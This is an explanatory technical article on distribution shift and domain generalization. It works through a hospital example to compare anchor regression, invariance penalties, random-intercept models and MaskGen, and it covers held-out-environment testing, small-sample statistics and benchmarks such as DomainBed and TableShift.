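minimise over β: E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xβ))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xβ))²]

P_A replaces a variable with its best linear prediction from the anchor, and Id leaves it unchanged. If the anchor is hospital identity, P_A(Y − Xβ) is the average prediction error in the patient's hospital. The first term then measures how much the errors vary within hospitals, and the second penalises hospital averages that differ from zero.

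One of their examples fits the earlier story about unrecorded frailty. Two equally large hospitals have average severities of +1 and −1. Within each, severity is the average plus frailty plus noise, and damage is severity plus twice frailty plus noise, where frailty and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal slope is 1. The fitted slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), and these are its errors in a new hospital whose average severity is t:

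| γ | Slope | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (within hospitals only) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (pooled training) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last row shows the link to instrumental variables, a standard tool in economics. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the feature and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Hospital identity qualifies here because average frailty is the same in both hospitals. Average severity and average damage both differ by 2 between the hospitals, so the ratio of these differences gives the causal slope, 1, without measuring frailty. As γ grows, anchor regression approaches this estimate, called two-stage least squares. But the causal slope is the best choice in the table only for the most extreme new hospital.

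The choice of γ determines which shifts the method guards against. Suppose the anchor moves the variables by M·A, where M is a matrix of fixed effects, and a new environment moves them by a vector v instead. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts with

v·vᵀ ⪯ γ · M·E[A·Aᵀ]·Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction the squared shift is at most γ times the average squared shift that the anchor caused in training. In the frailty example, γ = 5 covers new hospitals with an average severity between −2.24 and 2.24. The typical values of γ in the intensive-care study, up to 4, correspond to shifts up to twice as large as those in training. No value of γ protects against shifts in directions in which the training hospitals did not differ.

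The guarantee holds even if the anchor is an invalid instrument because it also affects the outcome or the hidden causes directly. In that case, the limit is no longer the causal slope.

In the three-hospital example, anchor regression with hospital identity as the anchor returns the pooled line for every γ. Every variable averages zero in both A and B, so the average error of any line is also zero in both, and the penalty vanishes. The two hospitals differ in the spread of severity and in charting, which this penalty does not measure.

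### Penalising differences in spread

Recent work addresses this blind spot. A method called DRIG, which Shen and colleagues published in 2026, extends anchor regression to environments that change the variance of the features as well as their average. It assumes a linear causal model and a reference environment without interventions. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop both assumptions. They compare two environments through G_e, the average products of the features with one another, and Z_e, the average products of the features with the outcome. As their penalty grows, the coefficients approach the solution of

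(G_B − G_A)·β = Z_B − Z_A

For hospitals A and B, the averages from the first table of the example give

2·β1 + 5·β2 = 2
5·β1 + 14·β2 = 6

so the limiting line is −0.67·X1 + 0.67·X2. Its errors are 1.56 in A and 0.89 in B, but 8.67 in C, the worst result so far.

This is consistent with their guarantee, which covers environments that differ from the training average in the same directions as the training environments differ from each other, by up to an amount that grows with the penalty. In every covered environment, the limiting line's error is at most 1.22, its average training error. Its error in C is higher, so C is never covered, however large the penalty. C reverses the meaning of the chart entry, which is a new type of difference rather than a larger version of the difference between A and B.

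Berarducci and colleagues treat robustness and causality as separate goals, and prove that the limit is causal only under further conditions. One condition is that the average product of each feature and the causal model's error is the same in both environments. For the chart entry this product is b, which is 1 in A and 2 in B, so the condition fails. If b were 1 in both hospitals, and they differed only in the spread of severity and the noise in the chart entry, the limit would use severity alone. The method can therefore remove an unstable feature whose noise varies between hospitals, but not one that hospitals define differently.

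### More environments leave less in common

The counting results are a reason to train on more environments, but each added environment also constrains the model further. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove that adding environments can only reduce the information about the outcome that a fully invariant representation retains. Their theorem applies to representations whose distribution given the outcome is the same in every environment, the condition suited to anticausal prediction. A similar result follows directly for IRM. A predictor that is optimal in ten hospitals is also optimal in any five of them, so adding hospitals can shrink the set of acceptable predictors but never enlarge it.

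Adding training environments can rule out more predictors. This helps at first, because the predictors ruled out rely on unstable features. In the example, a third hospital that shares the outcome mechanism would rule out the wrong line and keep the one that uses severity. But if the third hospital is the one whose treatment halves the effect of severity, and its charting is like A's, the severity line fails too. The only line with zero penalty in all three hospitals then predicts the average outcome for every patient. A strict penalty would therefore discard severity, even though it is useful in all three.

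Nguyen and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an experiment with a fixed training budget. As they added training environments, accuracy in a new environment rose and then fell. Lost information may not explain the whole decline, because a fixed budget may also leave less training for each environment.

One proposal is to require invariance only within groups of environments. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that decides from each input how much weight each expert gets. Training aligns an expert's features only across the environments that rely on it, and the router learns this grouping from the data. For example, one expert could use the relation between severity and damage under the old treatment, and another the relation under the new one. But the router receives only the inputs, so it has no basis for choosing the right expert unless they reveal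 which treatment a new hospital uses.

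## When the environment changes the outcome itself

The invariance methods described so far need at least one relation between features and outcome that holds in every environment, but such a relation may not exist. Two hospitals may diagnose the same disease by different criteria, and the same job may pay less in one state than in another. The environment then has a direct effect on the outcome, one that does not pass through any recorded feature. The causal diagram shows this effect as an arrow from the environment to Y.

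Suppose two hospitals have patients with the same distribution of features, but the average outcome is higher at the second. Any representation computed from those features also has the same distribution at both. If the distribution of outcomes given the representation were the same too, the average outcomes would be equal, but they differ. So no function of the features is invariant.

This argument has a gap. When the environment changes the outcome, it also changes any features that the outcome affects (its descendants), so the distributions of features differ across environments. A descendant that revealed the outcome perfectly would still be invariant, but real descendants are noisy. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, conclude that no representation is invariant in general when the environment directly affects the outcome.

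### A hospital where every outcome is higher

Let hospital D have Var(X1) = 1 and b = 1, like hospital A, except that every patient suffers 2 units more damage: Y = X1 + U + 2. A developer brings the two lines fitted in A and B to D and to some variations on it:

| Mean squared error | X1 alone | Pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Hospital D | 5.00 | 2.11 |
| Like D, but with charting reversed (b = −1) | 5.00 | 10.90 |
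| Like A, but staff score the same damage 2 higher | 5.00 | 4.61 |

In D, the severity line predicts 2 too low for the average patient. The pooled line does much better because it also uses the chart entry. That feature is unstable, but it is an effect of the damage, so it also averages 2 higher in D and raises the pooled line's predictions by 0.77.

When charting is reversed, the chart entry gives false information, and the pooled line lowers its predictions when it should raise them. In the last row, only the scoring of damage differs, as when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. The chart entry hardly helps there because it reflects the damage itself. It would help more if staff made the entry in response to the recorded score.

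No linear predictor using X1 and X2 is invariant between A and D. Its predictions are right on average in both only if the weight on X2 is 1. The outcome then rises one for one with the predictions only if the weight on X1, w1, satisfies w1² + w1 + 1 = 0, which has no real solution.

Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, use the outcome's descendants to learn how the outcome's mechanism has changed. Their method needs features from the new environment but no outcomes. Suppose damage is Y = a·X1 + U, where a differs between hospitals, and X2 = Y + V in all of them. The best line is then (a/2)·X1 + ½·X2. The slope of X2 on X1 is also a, so a developer can estimate a from the new hospital's features alone. In the earlier example of a hospital whose treatment halves the effect of severity, this gives an error of 0.50, compared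 with 1.25 for the severity line. Du and Xiang derive such relations for linear models. They require at least one recorded variable to be a direct effect of the outcome, since otherwise no recorded variable would respond to the change.

The same idea works in D, where the chart entries average 2 instead of 0. Adding 1 to the line 0.50·X1 + 0.50·X2 gives an error of 0.50. But suppose that in another hospital damage is normal and a new form raises every entry by 2. The features have the same distribution as in D, yet the correction gives an error of 4.50, compared with 1.00 for severity alone. We can distinguish the two hospitals only if we observe outcomes or know about the form.

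### Attributing a loss to each type of shift

A developer with some outcomes from the new environment can ask how much of a fall in accuracy comes from a Y|X shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the model's errors on the kinds of cases that both environments contain. If p and q are the densities of the features in the training and new environments, the shared population has density proportional to

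p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high only where both densities are high. Suppose 80% of the training patients are mildly ill and 20% severely ill, and the new hospital has the reverse. The model is wrong for 10% of mild and 20% of severe patients in training, and for 15% and 35% in the new hospital. The shared population is half mild and half severe, and the calculation moves from one hospital to the other in three steps:

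| Mix of patients | Error rates from | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 12% |
| Shared | Training | 15% |
| Shared | New hospital | 25% |
| New hospital | New hospital | 31% |

The error rises by 19 percentage points. Of these, 3 come from a larger share of hard cases that were already common in training, 10 from the Y|X shift, and 6 from cases that were rare in training. Cai and colleagues suggest that reweighting the training data may fix the first part, while the second requires new features or new outcomes and the third requires more of the rare cases.

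The split depends partly on the choice of shared population. The Y|X part would be 7 points with the training mix and 13 with the new hospital's mix. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little under other reasonable definitions of the shared population. The method also measures harm to only one model, so it can miss a change in P(Y | X) that doesn't affect that model's errors.

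The densities are unknown in real data, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which environment each case came from, and give the most weight to cases whose environment it can't identify. The method needs enough outcomes from the new environment to evaluate a model, but fewer than training one would require.

### How common are Y|X shifts?

Liu and colleagues used this method in the study of 169 large falls in accuracy described at the start. Their introduction gives a slightly lower figure than the one quoted there, attributing 80% of the falls mainly to Y|X shift. It caused more than 60% of the fall in 70.2% of the pairs. They selected these examples for closer study:

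| Prediction task | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
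| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly young to mostly old | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial shift within California, made by changing the mix of ages, so we know its cause, and the method gives the right answer. Among the natural shifts, only the one over time comes mostly from changes in the features. This is some reason to expect less trouble between years than between places, but it is only one example.

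#### When feature ranges barely overlap

A children's hospital and an adult hospital share almost no patients of the same age, so there is little data for comparing them. The comparison can also be undefined, because P(Y | age 4) has no meaning in a hospital that never treats four-year-olds. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that earlier error bounds contain terms that are undefined for this reason.

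Their solution uses optimal transport, which pairs the cases in one environment with those in the other so that the total distance between partners is small. A small additional penalty makes the pairing unique. The feature shift is the cost of the pairing, and the Y|X shift is the average distance between the outcome distributions of the partners. Chen and Xia prove that

new error ≤ training error + K·(feature shift) + L·(Y|X shift)

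where L limits how fast the loss can change with the outcome, and K how fast it can change with the features through the model's predictions.

Chen and Xia applied this to a competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The data covered 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, and thousands of participants had struggled to predict the temperature for new families. Chen and Xia trained on 60 families and tested on the other 120. Their estimated bound followed the test error closely, and they attribute the poor predictions for new families to a large Y|X shift between families.

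That attribution needs care, because this measure of Y|X shift can be large even when the mechanism has not changed. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 in one environment and from 1 to 2 in the other, and the outcome equals the feature in both. However the cases are paired, their outcomes differ by 1 on average, so the Y|X shift is 1 even though the same rule holds in both environments. Noise also inflates the estimate, because the estimator compares single outcomes instead of whole distributions. For two hospitals identical to A, perfect pairing on severity would give an estimate of about 1.13 when the true value is 0. The measure is useful for bounding a model's error, but is weaker evidence about why the outcomes differ.

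### A changed mechanism or a missing variable?

Missing features explain some Y|X shifts. In Liu and colleagues' income model, the lack of data on English proficiency explained most of the gap between California and Puerto Rico. Adding that feature made no significant difference for South Dakota, so it doesn't fix gaps between states in general. Cai and colleagues' main example is an employment model that was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong traces this gap to education, which affects employment but was not used in the model.

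Liu and colleagues found the language variable by fitting one model to each place, then using a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly graduates in management, business, finance, law and education, whose work depends on communication, which suggested that language was the missing variable.

A missing variable differs in practice from a changed mechanism because it varies within an environment. English proficiency varies among Californians, so a model can learn its effect from Californian data alone. A hospital's diagnostic threshold may also be unrecorded, but if it applies to every patient there, researchers can study its effect only by comparing hospitals. Ten hospitals then provide ten observations, however many patients they have.

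The meaning of a label can change between datasets of medical images. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) found this for chest X-rays in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, although Liu and colleagues expect Y|X shifts to be rarer in images, because people usually label an image from what it shows. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues trained networks on four large datasets, with more than 200,000 X-rays in total, and tested each network on the other datasets. The networks recognised an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs fairly well across datasets, but for "infiltration", a vaguer term, the predictions were inverted between two of the datasets.

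Cohen and colleagues conclude that the labels shifted more than the images did. They argue that a change in the images alone would not explain why more than half of the findings transferred well while the rest gave such variable results. This pattern supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it, because a change of scanner could hide some findings more than others. Relabelling provides stronger, more direct evidence. Three readers who relabelled some of the NIH images disagreed about airspace opacity on 10% of them, and relabelling elsewhere agreed very poorly with the original NIH labels for pneumonia.

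### Modelling the variation between environments

If the outcome mechanism does vary, a developer can model how it varies. Slavutsky and Blei use a random-intercept model, in which each environment e has its own constant γ_e:

average of Y = h(β·f(x) + γ_e), with γ_e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here f is a neural network shared by all environments, and h converts the score into an average outcome, such as a probability. The model assumes that γ_e is unrelated to the features. Medical statisticians have long used linear versions of this model for patients grouped by hospital. Using a neural network lets the method handle images and molecules.

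Training finds the β, f and σ that make the observed outcomes most probable. For one hospital, that probability is

∫ [ Π_i q(y_i | x_i, γ) ] · φ_σ(γ) dγ

where q is the model's probability for one patient's outcome and φ_σ is the normal density. The product is inside the integral because all patients in a hospital share the same γ. The fitted σ then measures how much hospitals differ after the model has accounted for the features.

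A new hospital's γ is unknown until it has outcome data, so the prediction averages over the distribution of γ. For a numerical outcome with normal noise, the average is β·f(x). For a yes-or-no outcome with a logistic h, averaging doesn't change which answer is more likely, but it moves the predicted probability toward 50%. If β·f(x) = 2 and σ = 2, the predicted risk falls from 88% to about 78%.

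#### Where the error comes from

Slavutsky and Blei aim for a low average error over environments drawn from the same population as the training ones. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), the average loss in log-probability from using distribution q when p is true. Adding and subtracting the logarithms of p(y|x) and p(y|f(x)) splits the average error into three parts:

E[KL(p(y|x,e) ‖ p(y|x))] + I(y; x | f(x)) + E[KL(p(y|f(x)) ‖ q(y|f(x)))]

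1. The first part comes from not knowing which environment the case belongs to. No predictor based on x alone can reduce it.
2. The second is the information about the outcome that the features contain but the representation has discarded.
3. The third comes from the limits of the final predictor. With finite data there is also estimation error.

An invariance method may increase the second part by discarding useful features. Slavutsky and Blei compare a representation f_inv, chosen to make the outcome as independent of the environment as possible, with the random-intercept representation f_RI. The latter discards less information when

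I(y; x | e, f_inv) − I(y; x | e, f_RI) > I(y; e | f_RI) − I(y; e | f_inv)

The left side is the extra accuracy that f_RI keeps within a known environment. The right side is how much more the outcome still depends on the environment once we know f_RI. If hospitals differ only in charting, for example, keeping the chart entry increases both sides. Keeping it improves accuracy on average if it adds more accuracy within each hospital than we lose by not knowing that hospital's charting habits.

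This condition is exact, but a developer cannot use it to choose a method in advance, because checking it requires the distribution over all environments, including the unseen ones. It also covers only the second part of the error. Slavutsky and Blei prove that when an invariant representation loses nothing, the smallest optimal representation is itself invariant, so the two approaches can agree.

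#### Results

In their simulation, the outcome depended on a cause and directly on the environment. There were 50 training environments and 50 test environments, with 1,000 cases in each. The random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible error at every strength of the direct effect, while pooled training, IRM and risk extrapolation did clearly worse. When the environment also changed the slope, which the random-intercept model does not allow for, its error was further from the lowest possible but still lower than that of the other methods.

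It also came closest to the best possible accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour affects the label and the direction of that effect reverses in some test environments. This test is less demanding than it looks, because a predictor that ignored colour could have achieved the best possible accuracy. An even digit has the label 1 at least 55% of the time whatever its colour, and an odd digit at most 45% of the time, so the best yes-or-no prediction never depends on colour.

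For real data, they predicted whether molecules are active in four laboratory tests, using groups of molecules with the same core structure as environments. These are the accuracies on new groups, where CLoVE is a method that penalises miscalibrated probabilities in each environment:

| Laboratory test | Pooled training | IRM | Risk extrapolation | CLoVE | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
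| 588342 | 81.0% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| 686979 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| 504332 | 64.9% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 69.3% | 72.5% | 77.1% |

The random-intercept model also gave the best probabilities on all four tests. However, its accuracy on the second and third tests was identical to three decimal places in every repetition, which is what would happen if it called every molecule inactive. If it did, giving every molecule the same probability of being active would have produced mean squared errors of about 0.142 and 0.116, slightly lower than the model's 0.149 and 0.120. The comparison may therefore show mainly that the other models were overconfident.

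On Camelyon17, the random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the best probabilities in the held-out hospitals. Since those hospitals differ mostly in staining and have balanced outcomes, this result does not show that a direct effect of the hospital on the outcome was the problem.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. As in the earlier comparison of average errors, pooling is hard to beat when there are many training environments. Consider very many hospitals like A, with damage shifted by a different amount in each (mean 0, standard deviation 2):

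| Method | Line | Average error in a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | X1 | 5.00 |
| Random intercept, many patients per hospital | 0.50·X1 + 0.50·X2 | 1.50 |
| Pooled training | 0.17·X1 + 0.83·X2 | 0.83 |

The random-intercept model predicts better than severity alone but worse than pooling. It treats the differences between hospitals as an intercept unrelated to the features, but here part of the shift can be predicted from the chart entry. The model should do best relative to pooling when the direct effect is unrelated to the features, and when there are so few hospitals that pooling fits chance differences between them as if they were effects of the features.

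### Training on stable and unstable features together

Discarding unstable features has a cost even when the outcome mechanism is stable. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove a limit on what stable features can achieve. Let X_s be the stable features and X_u the unstable ones, and suppose that X_u adds some information about the outcome in every environment. Then in each environment e,

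H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. A predictor that uses only stable features can't get below the right side, however much data it has.

Reaching the left side requires knowing how the unstable features behave in the new environment. In hospital C, the best line using both features beats severity alone, but the pooled line, which also uses both, does far worse. The theorem shows how much predictive performance is lost by requiring invariance, but it doesn't show that a model trained elsewhere can recover that loss.

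Their method, MaskGen, is designed to recover some of it in segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network receives the raw scan, which is unstable, and features from a frozen model called anatomix, which change little between scanners. Networks trained on both tend to rely on the scan, so MaskGen blanks out randomly chosen inputs at each training step, and the network often has to work without the scan. Diaz and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this prevents training from settling on a solution that ignores the stable features.

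Training on different subsets of the features can still produce a model that relies heavily on the unstable ones. Suppose a developer fits a line to data from hospitals A and B, using both features, severity alone and the chart entry alone equally often. The fitted line is 0.66·X1 + 0.38·X2. The weight on severity has doubled, but the weight on the chart entry has hardly changed, and the error in hospital C only falls from 3.21 to 2.58.

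The segmentation results are better than this suggests. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. GIN+IPA, which trains on heavily distorted images, was the strongest competitor overall. The last two columns are for training on only five patients:

| Task and shift | Scan only | GIN+IPA | MaskGen | Scan only, 5 patients | MaskGen, 5 patients |
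|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 53.4 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 | – | – |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| Heart, mild to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| Abdomen, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 | – | – |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

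The gains are large when the type of scan changes and small between hospitals, unless training data are scarce. On validation data, using both kinds of input with the best masking rate beat using the stable features alone on all six tasks, by 0.5 to 5.9 points, which is consistent with the theorem.

MaskGen does not solve the problem of hospital D, because its theory assumes that the environment affects only the unstable features, so the distribution of the outcome given the stable features is the same everywhere. The random-intercept model is for cases where this invariance does not hold, while MaskGen is for cases where it holds but relying on it alone loses too much predictive accuracy.

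### What a defender of invariance can reply

Slavutsky and Blei judge methods by their average error, but a defender of invariance can object that the worst case matters more. This objection still has force when the environment directly affects the outcome. Suppose a new hospital may shift all damage by up to 2 units in either direction and may chart in any way. Predicting from severity alone then has a worst-case error of 5.00. No predictor can do better, because the chart entry may be pure noise (b = 0), and nothing else indicates whether the shift is +2 or −2. The direct effect raises the lowest achievable worst-case error from 1.00 to 5.00, but predicting from severity alone still achieves it.

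The reply fails if charting is reliable. With b = 1 in every hospital, the line 0.17·X1 + 0.83·X2 has a worst-case error of 0.83. Whether to keep an unstable feature therefore depends on whether its meaning might change at the same time as the outcome. The reply also fails if the shift in the outcome has no limit, because every predictor's worst-case error may then be infinite, which leaves no basis for choosing between them by that standard.

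The defender is also right that how much the error matters depends on what the predictions are for. In hospital D the severity line is wrong by 2 for the average patient, but it ranks patients exactly as well as in A. The error therefore doesn't affect a hospital that only wants to know which ten patients to see first, but a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed level of predicted damage will miss many patients who need treatment.

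### Measure more, model the variation, or collect local outcomes

Measuring another variable is the best remedy when a plausible candidate varies within the training environments, as language does in California. Adding that variable to the model can restore invariance, and the model can then be used in places where no outcomes have been measured. The test is whether the Y|X part of the loss shrinks when the variable is added.

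Modelling the variation makes sense when no such variable is available, the new environment has no outcomes yet, and there are enough training environments to estimate how much they differ. Ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of σ. The model handles differences in overall level, but a developer who expects slopes to differ needs one that lets slopes vary too.

A few local outcomes often help more than either. If hospital D differs only by a constant, the average error of the severity line on n local patients estimates that constant, and correcting for it gives an expected error of 1 + 1/n for later patients. Ten patients reduce the expected error from 5.00 to 1.10. The random-intercept model helps here too, because σ determines how much of the correction to apply when the sample is small. With σ = 2, a developer should apply 80% of the correction suggested by one patient and 98% of that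 suggested by ten.

Real shifts are rarely a single constant, but small samples still help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 transfers between American states. They wrote out each person's census record as text, converted the text into numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on them. Updating the network with 32 people from the new state improved predictions of public insurance coverage by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest transfers. Choosing the settings took another 32 local outcomes, so the method needs 64 in total. The choice of people also matters. Liu and colleagues found that 250 Puerto Ricans from the group where the two models disagreed most improved accuracy more than 250 chosen at random.

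Cohen and colleagues oppose training on local labels because a model may learn the local radiologists' biases. Whether they are right depends on the outcome being predicted. If the outcome is death or a laboratory value measured in the same way everywhere, local outcomes are facts about the patients the model will serve. If it is a diagnosis, a model fitted to local labels will reproduce local criteria, and its measured accuracy will rise even if those criteria are poor. The hospital should then first decide which definition it wants and have a sample of its own cases relabelled to that definition.

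## Checking transfer on held-out environments

The most direct evidence of whether a predictor will work in a new hospital is how well predictors built in the same way perform in hospitals that contributed no training data. Many methods have a theorem or an experiment in their favour, but a developer with records from five hospitals can use one of them and still not know whether the resulting predictor will work in a sixth.

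### Leave-one-environment-out testing

Leave-one-environment-out testing means training on all environments but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each. Every round produces a different predictor, so the procedure tests the developer's whole recipe, including the choice of features and settings. These are the results for pooled training in the three example hospitals:

| Held-out hospital | Line fitted to the other two | Error | Error of severity alone |
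|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91·X1 + 0.07·X2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| B | X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.32·X1 + 0.39·X2 | 3.21 | 1.00 |

Severity alone does better on average (1.00 against 1.69) and in the worst hospital. The results of pooled training also depend heavily on how varied the data are. The chart entry has opposite meanings in A and C, so a line fitted to both gives it no weight, even without an invariance penalty.

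Without C, the same test gives the wrong answer. A line fitted to A has an error of 1.00 in B, and a line fitted to B has an error of 0.68 in A, so using the chart entry looks at least as good as using severity alone. Leave-one-environment-out testing can't detect a kind of difference that is absent from the available hospitals.

Developers should report results for each held-out environment separately, because an average can hide where a method fails. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list earlier results for the DIVA method on handwritten digits, where each environment is an angle of rotation. Its average accuracy was 97.2%. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the held-out digits were rotated by 15 or 30 degrees, but only 95.3% at 0 degrees and 94.5% at 75. Those two angles are the ends of the range, so the model had to extrapolate. A model trained on adult hospitals would probably also have to extrapolate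 to a children's hospital.

The choice of environments can also change the result of a transfer check. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses versions of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label in most environments and disagrees in one. Standard methods did well in the environments where colour agreed with the label and badly in the one where it was reversed. The gap remained after another environment with agreeing colours was added. Adding a second reversed environment brought the worst result much closer to the median, because some of the training data then showed the reversal.

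### Choosing settings without the test environment

Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that can decide whether they beat pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- Choose the settings that work best on held-back cases from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings that work best on the one left out.
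- Choose the settings that work best on cases from the test environment.

The last rule is useful for finding out what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but it can't support a claim of transfer, because it uses outcomes from the test environment.

Held-back cases from the training hospitals are plentiful and easy to get, but a model can score well on them by using shortcuts, as in hospitals A and B. Holding out whole training hospitals is closer to the real task, though it takes more computation. With five hospitals and 20 candidate settings, the developer holds out each hospital in turn, runs the inner test on the remaining four (4 × 20 fits), and then refits once with the chosen setting. That makes 5 × 81 = 405 fits, which is easy for a regression but takes a lot of computation for a large neural network.

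Information about the test environment can also leak through pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that image models usually start from a network already trained on a large labelled collection of photographs. If that collection contains pictures like those in the held-out environment, the environment isn't really unseen. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also recommend holding out several environments at once instead of one. *NICO++* (2023), an image benchmark, treats the usual practice of holding out one as a compromise that researchers accept because most datasets contain so few environments.

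The pooled model needs to be tuned as carefully as the methods it is compared with. If a developer tries 100 settings for a new method but uses the defaults for the pooled model, the results reflect the difference in tuning as much as the difference between the methods.

### Five hospitals are five observations

Suppose a developer tests predictors in five held-out hospitals with 20,000 patients each. The accuracies are 86%, 84%, 81%, 79% and 70%, with an average of 80%. Treating the 100,000 patients as independent gives a standard error of

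√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.13 percentage points

and a 95% confidence interval from 79.7% to 80.3%. That interval describes new patients from these five hospitals. For a claim about new hospitals, the relevant variation is between hospitals, where the accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The standard error of their average is 6.2/√5 ≈ 2.8 points. With only five observations the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 72% to 88%.

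The 100,000 patients are therefore about as informative as 200 patients each from a different hospital. Ten times as many patients from the same five hospitals would barely change the interval, because chance within a hospital accounts for only about 0.3 points of the variation. Ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each would narrow the interval from ±7.7 to ±4.4 points, if they varied as much as these five.

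An interval for the average still doesn't tell the sixth hospital what to expect. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for one new hospital is

80 ± 2.78 × 6.2 × √(1 + 1/5)

or 61% to 99%. There is a cruder calculation that needs no bell curve. If the new hospital is a random draw from the same population as the five, the chance that it does worse than all of them is 1 in 6. Bringing that down to 1 in 20 takes 19 hospitals.

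Having only five hospitals also limits comparisons between methods. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win in all five hospitals 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so if we count only wins, even winning in every hospital isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the differences can add evidence, but the developer should compute the difference separately for each hospital.

These calculations are somewhat optimistic because they treat the five results as independent. Any two of the five predictors share three training hospitals, and hospitals in one network may resemble each other because they share a history, as ten rodent species do.

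### Pooled training on image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the DomainBed test suite in 2020 because papers were each using different datasets, networks and selection rules. The first version compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, and the version published in 2021 compared fourteen. Much of the apparent progress disappeared when every method was tested under the same conditions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation, and uses uniform conditions to compare nine newer methods that combine several types of input.

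Later studies mostly agree. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, start from the finding that most algorithms don't beat simple baselines, and split the algorithms' errors into components to learn why. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods did about as well as pooled training on four WILDS datasets. Its own causally motivated method was an exception, doing better on almost all of the datasets and beating the previous leader on three. However, the comparison took the competitors' scores from a public leaderboard and earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods under one protocol.

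Averaging results over all kinds of shift may hide some successes. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, in which the relation between a feature and the outcome changes. A new scanner mainly causes diversity shift, while a new charting habit causes correlation shift. Invariance methods are designed for correlation shift, so a poor average over a benchmark suite dominated by new drawing styles and camera angles is weak evidence against them.

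### TableShift

Hospital records look more like spreadsheets than photographs, which makes *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) more relevant here. It contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, selected because a well-tuned standard model did worse in the new environment. The authors tuned each of 19 methods with 100 trials, and chose settings using only data from the training environments. These are some of the falls in accuracy for the best standard tree model:

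| Task | What changes | Fall in accuracy (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer correct | School | 34.5 | 1.1 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 | 0.1 |
| Death in intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours | Length of stay | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Voting | Region | 2.6 | 1.6 |
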